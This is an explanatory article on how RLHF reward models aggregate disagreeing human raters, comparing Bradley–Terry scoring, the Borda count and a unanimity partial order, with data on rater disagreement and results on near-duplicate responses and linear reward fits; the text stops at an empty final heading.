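# Modeling disagreeing human raters as a unanimity partial order in preference learning

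## Conflicting ratings, reward models and partial orders

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make between alternatives. Developers of language models rely on it for judgments that nobody can write down a rule for, such as which of two explanations is clearer or how bluntly a model should deliver criticism. The people who make these choices, called raters, often disagree. The standard method turns all their choices into one number per response, which ranks all the responses even when the raters disagree on the order. An alternative is to rank one response above another only when every rater agrees, and to leave the other pairs unranked. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked.

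### From comparisons to a trained model

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model that can already follow instructions writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Each label shows only that the rater preferred one response to the other, and both may be wrong. In some interfaces, raters also mark how much better the chosen response is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but most developers reduce this to a plain choice before training.

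Developers then fit a reward model, a function $r$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number. One way to build it is to remove the final layer of a pretrained language model and put a small component that outputs a score in its place. To connect scores with choices, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

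$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A 1-point lead gives a response a 73% chance of winning, and a 3-point lead about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over three public datasets. The responses that raters had chosen averaged 17.06 points in one dataset and −4.23 in another, and the team warns against using these averages to rank the datasets.

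Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the loss that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response the rater chose, $y^-$ the one the rater passed over, and $\theta$ the parameters of the reward model. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points, and about 3.05 when it trails by 3.

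Suppose three raters judge the same pair and two of them prefer $y$. No score can fit all three labels. The loss on this pair is lowest when $y$'s score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than the other's, which gives $y$ a predicted two-thirds chance of being preferred. The loss doesn't depend on who gave each label, so the fitted scores are the same whether one rater wavered across three labels or three raters firmly disagree.

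The last step trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score well. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta^{-1}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A larger $\beta$ weakens this penalty. In the ideal case, the solution is $\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Because the score is in the exponent, a small difference in score between two responses can shift a lot of probability when $\beta$ is large.

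RLHF is now one stage of training among several. In Rufus-Air it is the last of eight, after stages that mostly use rewards that are harder to game, such as whether a program passes its tests. Chang and colleagues use the reward model only for open-ended quality, where no such check exists, and they use an existing model instead of collecting new labels. Frontier developers still pay for human judgments. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, that it engages workers for "preference selection" among other tasks. Human comparisons are therefore now used largely for questions on which reasonable people differ.

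Early work treated such differences mainly as a problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four responses only about 60% of the time, and discusses this as a difficulty for quality control. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and that conflicts between them are noise around a common truth. If raters instead disagree because their values differ, fitting the reward model amounts to making a collective decision.

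### Three raters and four responses

Suppose, for example, that a user asks for feedback on a weak short story. Response A is blunt, B is encouraging, C hedges, and D misreads the story. Each of three raters assigns every response a utility, a number for how good the rater thinks it is.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.33 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5.67 |
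| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |

All three raters put D last, but they disagree about every pair among A, B and C. Rater 1 prefers both A and C to B, while raters 2 and 3 prefer B to both. Rater 2 prefers C to A, while raters 1 and 3 prefer A to C. The average ratings still produce a full ranking of B, A, C, D.

Real raters do not report utilities, and a reward model has to work from their choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models the situation by giving each rater a hidden utility for every response and some random noise in choosing. The training signal is then the average of the raters' choice probabilities. With the utilities above and the noise in the Bradley–Terry formula, rater 1 picks B over A about 0.2% of the time, rater 2 about 99.8% and rater 3 about 73%. The average is 57.7%. Three raters who all put B ahead of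 A by a mere 0.31 points would produce the same 57.7%, so the pooled figure cannot separate a mild consensus from a sharp split. (The score fitted to such figures is not in general the average utility; it follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives the same order here if every pair comes up equally often.)

Training the policy then amplifies B's lead. Suppose the rewards are the average ratings, which put B ahead by a third of a point, and the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. The trained policy writes B 1.4 times as often as A at $\beta = 1$ and 28 times as often at $\beta = 10$. At the higher setting, Rater 1 will rarely see A, despite rating it three times as high as B.

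### What a partial order records

The notation $x \succsim y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) defines a preference as any such relation that is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$, then $x \succsim z$). A preference is complete if, for any two options $x$ and $y$, at least one of $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim x$ holds. A partial order need not be complete. Strictly, a relation that also allows ties between different options is a preorder, but the distinction doesn't matter here, so this section calls both partial orders.

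The unanimity order applies this to a group. If $u_i$ is the utility function of rater $i$, then

$$x \succsim y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u_i(x) \ge u_i(y) \text{ for every rater } i.$$

One response ranks strictly above another when no rater thinks it worse and at least one thinks it better. In the example, A, B and C each rank above D, and the order contains no other rankings.

Two responses are indifferent, or tied, when $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim x$ both hold, which here requires every rater to give them equal utilities. They are incomparable when neither holds, because some rater prefers $x$ and another prefers $y$. A and B are incomparable. To see how this differs from a tie, let A′ be a version of A that every rater scores 0.1 points higher. If A and B were tied, A′ would have to beat B. But A′ and B remain incomparable, since rater 2 still gives B 8 points and A′ only 2.1.

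For the same reason, a score cannot represent a partial order simply by assigning equal numbers to incomparable options. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three programs and three tests. The first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first is better than the third, and the second is incomparable to both. Giving the second program the same score as each of the others would force the first and third to tie, which erases the only comparison the tests established.

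Common labelling schemes also fail to separate ties from uncertainty or incomparability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses a graded scheme in which a zero label can mean either that the rater finds two responses about equal or that the rater is unsure which is better. An unsure rater may not know enough to judge, or may be unable to weigh one merit against another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps in a ranking that more knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing would close because the merits cannot be compared on a common basis. The unanimity order does not record which kind it contains. If rater 1 dislikes B only because of a factual mistake about what helps new writers, correcting the mistake might put B above A for everyone. Better information would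 not have that effect if rater 1 simply values candour more than the others do.

An option is undominated when no available alternative ranks strictly above it. In the example, A, B and C are undominated, but D is not. Being undominated is weaker than being best, because a best option is at least as good as every alternative, and the example has no such option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who prefers one object to all the others can choose it without ranking the rest, so a choice does not always need a complete order. But when there is no best option, the choice needs a further rule for picking among the undominated ones.

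### The average or the unanimity order

Should training aim to learn the average ranking B, A, C, D, or only the three comparisons that the raters share?

The main reason for averaging the ratings is that a policy has to choose a response when a user sends the story, and an average score determines which one. The unanimity order rules out D but doesn't choose among the remaining responses. It also ignores the size of gains and losses. Moving from C to B lowers rater 1's score by two points and raises the other two raters' scores by a total of six, but the order would leave B and C unranked however large the gain was. Adding a fourth rater who rates D highest, even by mistake, would leave every pair unranked.

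Learning a single score also has a statistical advantage. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a toy case with $K$ responses in which a single score underlies people's choices. A reward model can use all $K-1$ comparisons that involve a response, while a model that learns every pair separately has only that pair's labels, and the upper bound on its error is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$. This is a weaker argument against the unanimity order than against learning each pair separately, because one could fit a score for each rater and pool that rater's comparisons, though each score would then be fit to fewer labels.

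The average, however, settles conflicts of values without showing that it has done so. Halpern and colleagues make this complaint about reward modelling in general, which they say fixes tradeoffs among competing values while obscuring how it resolved them. In the example, doubling all of rater 1's utilities preserves every preference of rater 1 between responses, but it changes the average ranking to A, B, C, D. A different response now comes first only because the units on one rater's scale changed. The unanimity order does not change, because it never compares one rater's points with another's.

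In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert traces the practice of using a single reward score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that someone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms, including completeness, chooses as if maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. Lambert argues that the preferences in RLHF data satisfy essentially none of those axioms. A group's shared preferences can be incomplete even when the data aren't messy. Each of the three raters ranks all four responses, but the preferences they share still leave some pairs unranked.

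The policy still has to choose a response. If it writes B, it overrides rater 1's preference, whatever the developers learned from the ratings beforehand. The partial order can separate the part of the choice that the raters' agreement supports from the part that needs another justification. Whether that separation is worth the extra work depends on how often raters conflict over values and whether anyone uses the gaps in the order.

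A policy also doesn't strictly need a single reward to learn from. Yamashita and colleagues train a model directly on a partial order, by raising the total probability of all the complete rankings consistent with its comparisons. In a controlled programming task, their method reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program in all fifteen runs, while training on the share of tests passed reached that level in seven. But the comparisons came from automatic tests, and a program that passes every test ranks above every program that fails any, so the policy can aim for a result that is best on all the tests. Among the four responses to the short story, none ranks above A, B or C, so the policy has no single best response to aim for.

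## How often raters disagree, and why

The unanimity order leaves a pair of responses unranked when raters prefer opposite ones, so it ranks fewer pairs when they disagree more often. Whether it should leave a pair unranked depends on why they disagree. Many preference datasets can't be used to find out how often or why raters disagree, because only one person judged each pair or the publishers released a single combined label.

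### Disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) analyzes each rater's labels in two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, marking either a tie or a slight or significant preference for one response. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the paper treats the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. It also restores the pairs that HelpSteer2's creators had dropped because the raters disagreed too much.

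The study counts a pair of responses as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless all their preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

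To find out why raters diverged, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. Raters can diverge on a pair for several reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
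| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. They attribute over 75% of disagreements at least partly to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. But the researchers identified these causes by judging the pairs themselves, and they often differed. When three of them labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about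 harmlessness, which probably explains why its raters disagreed about refusals so much more.

The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 for pairs where some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. The researchers describe the gaps for disputed pairs as similar to those for agreed ones. That slightly overstates the similarity, since 1.22 is about halfway between 1.57 and 0.86, the gap for pairs that most raters called a tie.

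Still, a small gap was no use for spotting disputes. The researchers measured how often a detector based on the gap would rate a strongly disputed pair as more likely to be disputed than an undisputed one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every label instead of the majority's did not help. Language models acting as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one named a winner for 74% of the diverging pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

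### Agreement across countries and larger panels

Published agreement figures are often much higher because developers remove disagreement before they measure it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries or regions, with three to five raters per pair. They report a kappa of 0.89, but they first kept only the three labels that agreed most on each pair, then dropped the pairs where even those three differed widely. If five raters split three to two, the dataset can record them as unanimous. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes similar filtering, which brought the kappa for helpfulness to 0.71. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured 0.39 with the discarded labels restored, though apparently for preferences rather than single scores.

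*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that keeps each rater's choices. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The team also surveyed nationally representative samples from the same countries, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among four responses, two of which expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the values tested accounted for little of the difference between countries.

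Ordinary datasets can hide this variation because their responses resemble one another. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others prefer a secular one. Across 21 language models, a set of four responses sampled in the usual way contained one with traditional values only 15% of the time. If both responses in a pair are secular, raters who differ about religion may well agree on which is better.

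Recruiting raters from many countries doesn't guarantee that they judge the same responses either. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses to prompts they had written themselves, so the data can't be used to measure how often two people agree on the same pair. Two years later, for *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to compare four models. The model adapted to each person's earlier ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's ratings together. This may mean that people's preferences have a lot in common. But Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained on pooled ratings can also learn some individual differences, because people with different preferences tend to ask different things.

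In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more labels per pair. They had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, which have many good answers. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their labels were split almost evenly among all the options. Reward models tracked the average human judgment less well on the most disputed pairs. Some of that drop is expected, because the two responses in a disputed pair have similar average support, which leaves less of a difference to track.

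Raters also disagree about harm. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item, compared with 0.27 for toxicity ratings and 0.44 for politeness ratings. Like kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is at chance level.

### Four sources of disagreement

In the earlier example of a user who asks for feedback on a weak short story, two raters might disagree about the blunt and the encouraging response for four different reasons. One of them might have clicked carelessly, which is labelling noise. They might have read the request differently because it is ambiguous about whether the user wants an edit or moral support. They might hold different factual beliefs about whether blunt criticism helps new writers improve. Or they might agree about its effects but differ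 in values, with one caring more about candour. All four causes can produce exactly the same labels.

The simplest check for noise is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The changed answers included both reversals and answers of "about the same".

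If raters were interchangeable, two of them would agree with each other as often as one rater agrees with their own earlier choice. Lasting differences between people would create a gap between these two rates, measured on the same pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same person rarely rates an output twice, so researchers can seldom compare the two. Without that comparison, a high rate of disagreement is weak evidence of lasting differences. A rater who picks their favourite 80% of the time will repeat a choice 68% of the time, and four such raters with the same favourite would all agree on only 41% of pairs. This much noise could in principle produce as many disagreements as MultiPref contains.

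Some of this noise comes from people who have no real preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. They had picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the numbers don't show how common inconsistency is. They also looked at the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which American raters score how harmful a prompt is. When the same rater scored two prompts with equivalent meanings, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their noise would not simply cancel out in a large sample.

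Other evidence shows that noise can't be the whole explanation. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions of a consensus, which would not happen if raters differed only by chance. In a case study where people judged one another's labels, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to stable tendencies of individual raters, not to unclear items alone. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels for 500 items, and later reviewed them. After they rejected the labels they no longer stood by, an average of 1.5 different labels per item remained. However, earlier raters had already disagreed on these items.

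Asking a rater the same question twice does not reveal that its wording is ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may give the same answer every time, so researchers have to ask for their reasons. Raters in Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters instead gave an overall preference on each of 23 pairs and then compared the responses on two or three specific attributes. Agreement on a pair ranged from 0.40 to 1.00 for the overall preference and from 0.58 to 1.00 for the attributes. Raters who agree on the attributes but not on the winner probably weight those attributes differently. The researchers chose most of the pairs because AI judges had disagreed about them, so the result can't show how often this happens.

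Beliefs and values are harder to separate, because a rater expresses both in one choice. A survey can cover them in separate questions. To build a synthetic preference dataset covering 20 countries, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, kept the 41 of 59 groups of survey questions that were about what people ought to do. They left out those about personal habits or about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. When two raters disagree about which response is better, a researcher could give both the same evidence and ask them again. If they then agreed, their disagreement was probably about facts. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to check claims online, but their agreement figure also reflects heavy filtering, so we can't tell from it how much the checking helped.

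Direct conflicts may be rarer where answers are easier to check. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares the verdicts of trained experts and members of the public on 209 pairs, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining cases, one group saw a tie and the other did not.

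The best evidence of differing values is the survey behind Community Alignment, because people chose among responses that the team built to express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people may still have chosen for other reasons.

### Which disagreements justify a gap

Disagreement caused by noise is no reason to leave a pair unranked. If every rater prefers the encouraging response and one clicks the wrong button, the raters still share a ranking, and more labels would help recover it.

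Raters can disagree about an ambiguous prompt even if they would all prefer the blunt response for a user who wants an edit and the encouraging one for a user who wants support. An accurate record would then have two rankings, one for each reading of the prompt. Leaving the pair unranked discards both rankings and draws attention away from a third option, asking the user what they want.

When raters disagree because one of them is mistaken about a fact, their disagreement is only a weak reason to leave the pair unranked. Leaving it unranked is reasonable if the evidence is unsettled, though more research might resolve the disagreement. Raters with different factual beliefs can also agree on a choice for incompatible reasons, which casts doubt on some unanimous rankings.

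The case for leaving a pair unranked is strongest when raters disagree because their values differ, since more information would not settle the dispute and any ranking would favor one rater's values over the other's.

By that standard, many of the disputes in *Diverging Preferences* justify gaps, since a taste for short answers is a real preference. But the stakes are low, because a user who wants a shorter answer can ask for one, and a developer who picks a default length does little harm. The unanimity order still leaves the same gap for a dispute over length as for one over whether to help with a dangerous request.

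### How often every rater agrees

Taken at face value, the labels in *Diverging Preferences* would leave more than 39% of MultiPref's pairs and more than 24% of HelpSteer2's unranked. Those percentages exclude pairs on which raters split but had only slight preferences. Neither percentage separates conflicting values from the other three sources of disagreement, so conflicting values alone could leave far fewer pairs unranked.

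Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, because an added rater can break an agreement but can't resolve a disagreement. Suppose that 90% of a population prefers one response and 10% the other. Four people picked at random will all agree 66% of the time, ten people 35% of the time, and 25 people only 7% of the time. A small panel therefore makes the population look more united than it is.

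A panel of 25 raters might still agree that a response that misreads the story is worse than the others, but they would rarely agree on how to rank the competent ones. A developer who wants the partial order to rank more of the responses has to reduce the noise first, and may also have to require agreement among a few representative points of view instead of every individual.

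## What fitting a single score does to disagreement

A reward model that gives each response one score has to combine the raters' conflicting preferences into a single ranking. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. In practice, reward models compute scores from features that many responses share, and this restriction can reverse even a preference that all the raters hold.

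### Scores follow average win rates

Take one prompt, and suppose developers know the exact win rate $P(y \succ z)$ of every response $y$ against every other response $z$. Suppose also that each response can have any score, whatever the others have. If developers form pairs by drawing two responses independently from a distribution $D$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

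Its derivative with respect to one response's score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

The left side is the average win rate of $y$, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict for it. (A response compared with itself counts as half a win on both sides.) The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so one response scores higher than another exactly when its average win rate is higher, which is how the Borda count ranks candidates.

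Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and several others restated it later, all assuming that people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption. Anderson and colleagues stated it in nearly this form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved it for RLHF, where the labels depend on who the rater was but the reward model doesn't receive that information.

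In the example of feedback on a weak short story, suppose each of the three raters always picks the response they rate higher. The table shows how many raters prefer each row's response to each column's.

| | A (blunt) | B (encouraging) | C (hedging) | D (misreads) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

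The scores therefore rank the responses B, A, C, D. But D loses every comparison, so lowering its score always reduces the loss, and no finite score minimizes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a single finite solution and keeps the same ranking. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the gaps between B and A and between A and C each approach 0.47 points, while D's score keeps falling.

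These scores don't reproduce the win rates they were fitted to. Each of the three disputed pairs has a win rate of 67%, but the scores predict 61% for B over A, 61% for A over C and 72% for B over C. Matching all three would require a gap of 0.69 points in each pair, which is impossible because the gap between B and C is the sum of the other two.

### What the Borda count ignores

When raters choose without noise, the Borda count depends only on how each rater ranks the responses. Doubling rater 1's utilities, which moved A to the top of the average ratings, doesn't change it. But the Borda count also ignores real differences in how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the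 assistant mention it less. This helps the majority a little and greatly harms the students who need the grant.

A better fitting procedure cannot fully solve this problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with two raters, two responses and unlimited comparisons, any algorithm's estimate of the average utilities can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. A policy trained on the scores can therefore fall well short of the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, and its spread can reveal disagreement between raters.

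Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring responses that many people find acceptable over responses with narrower but stronger support. Critics of the rule say this rewards blandness. In the story example, the hedging response does not benefit from this, because two of the three raters prefer A to it and two prefer B to it.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If rater 1 falsely claimed to prefer D to B, B would have one fewer win and tie with A. The unanimity order would change too, because B would no longer rank above D.

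Developers who keep only the majority's label for each pair change the voting rule, perhaps unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, B wins three contests, A two, C one and D none, so the ranking stays the same. The two rules can give different rankings when the set of responses changes.

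### Near-duplicates and the choice of responses

A response's average win rate depends on its opponents, so adding new responses can put A above B. Changing how often each of the four responses is drawn could never do this, because A and B do equally well against C and D, and B beats A directly.

Suppose the developers also sample two versions of A with small flaws that every rater notices. A beats both versions three to nothing and gains six wins. B beats each of them two to one and gains four. A now leads B by 12 wins to 11, although two of the three raters still prefer B to A and nobody has changed their mind. Under the Copeland rule, B would stay first. The unanimity order would rank A above its two flawed versions and leave every relation among the original four responses unchanged.

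The direction of the change depends on whether raters can see the flaws. If they can't tell the versions apart and split evenly between them, B's lead over A grows from 0.47 to 0.56 points, and it approaches 0.69 as more copies are added. Either way, the scores change without any new information about how A compares with B.

Such duplicates are likely because a language model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of paraphrases of an answer reflects the sampling method at least as much as anyone's preferences.

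Procaccia and colleagues call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate barely changes the existing scores and gives the duplicate nearly the same score as the original. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property and propose a weighted version that has it. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response, so near-duplicates split a single weight. If three indistinguishable versions of A share the weight of one response, B's lead returns to 0.47.

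The guarantee requires win rates to change smoothly with the distance between responses, so it doesn't cover tiny flaws that every rater notices. In that case, splitting A's weight equally among its three versions leaves A and B exactly tied. Someone also has to choose the embedding (the list of numbers that represents each response) and the distance measure, which together determine which responses count as similar. Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

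### How shared features can reverse a unanimous preference

When every response has its own free score, the Borda count never contradicts the unanimity order. If every rater prefers $y$ to $z$, then for each rater $y$ beats $z$ and everything that $z$ beats, so $y$ has more wins in total. The ranking B, A, C, D keeps all three comparisons that the raters share.

A reward model can't work this way in practice, because it has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes each score from features of the response. In the simplest case, the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them, $r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle$, where $\phi(y)$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights. Training can then change one response's score only by changing weights that also affect the scores of other responses.

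Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction can break unanimity. Their theorem covers methods that minimize a sum of losses $\ell\big(r_\theta(\text{loser}) - r_\theta(\text{winner})\big)$ over the raters' choices. The loss $\ell$ must take some value below $\ell(0)$, so that giving every response the same score isn't automatically optimal, and must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. For any such loss, there are responses and raters for which the best linear fit scores $z$ above $y$ although every rater prefers $y$. Two common choices, the Bradley–Terry loss $\ell(t) = \ln(1+e^t)$ and the hinge loss, meet these conditions.

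The theorem also covers majorities. Even when some linear score would agree with the majority on every pair, the fitted score may not.

The proof uses six responses with two features each. Calling the features formality and warmth makes the example easier to follow, though real embeddings rarely have features with such clear meanings. Three of the responses, F, G and H, are well separated, and each has a near-copy among the other three.

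| Response | Formality | Warmth | Utility for raters 1 and 2 | Utility for rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| F′ | 1.99 | 1 | 4.99 | −1.99 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| G′ | 0.99 | 1 | 3.99 | −0.99 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Raters 1 and 2 like formality and care three times as much about warmth. Rater 3 dislikes formality and doesn't care about warmth. They disagree about every pair except one: all three prefer H′, which is slightly warmer and slightly less formal, to H. (The published proof gives the majority equal weights on the two features, which would make them prefer H. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note the error and say that a corrected value establishes the theorem.)

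The first fit uses only F, G and H. F beats G, G beats H and F beats H, each by two raters to one. The same calculation as in the story example gives best scores that put F 0.47 points above G, and G 0.47 points above H. F has one more unit of formality than G and the same warmth, so a unit of formality must be worth 0.47 points. G has one more unit of both than H and is also 0.47 points higher, so warmth must be worth nothing.

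Adding the near-copies hardly changes these weights. The fitted score therefore penalizes H′ for its small loss of formality and gives it almost no credit for its warmth. H′ scores about 0.005 points below H, although every rater prefers H′.

The unanimous labels can't correct this because H and H′ differ so little. Moving H′ from 0.005 points behind H to 0.005 points ahead would reduce the loss on each of those three labels by only about 0.005. The twelve pairs that compare responses from different groups have feature differences about a hundred times as large, so any change of weights affects their loss far more.

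The error affects more than near-identical pairs, because the model also applies the wrong weights to new responses. All three raters would prefer a response with formality −2 and warmth 1 over H, but the fitted model would score that response about 0.94 points lower than H.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When raters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction incurs a high loss, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons whose feature differences are large or point in common directions then have the most influence on how this limited weight is divided among the features.

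They show that limiting the weights can reverse a preference even with a single rater. Suppose the rater's utility is 0.1 times the first feature plus the second, and the responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The rater prefers the third response to the second. If the squares of the weights must sum to 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because that feature distinguishes the first response from the other two. The fitted score then ranks the third response below the second.

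### More flexible reward models

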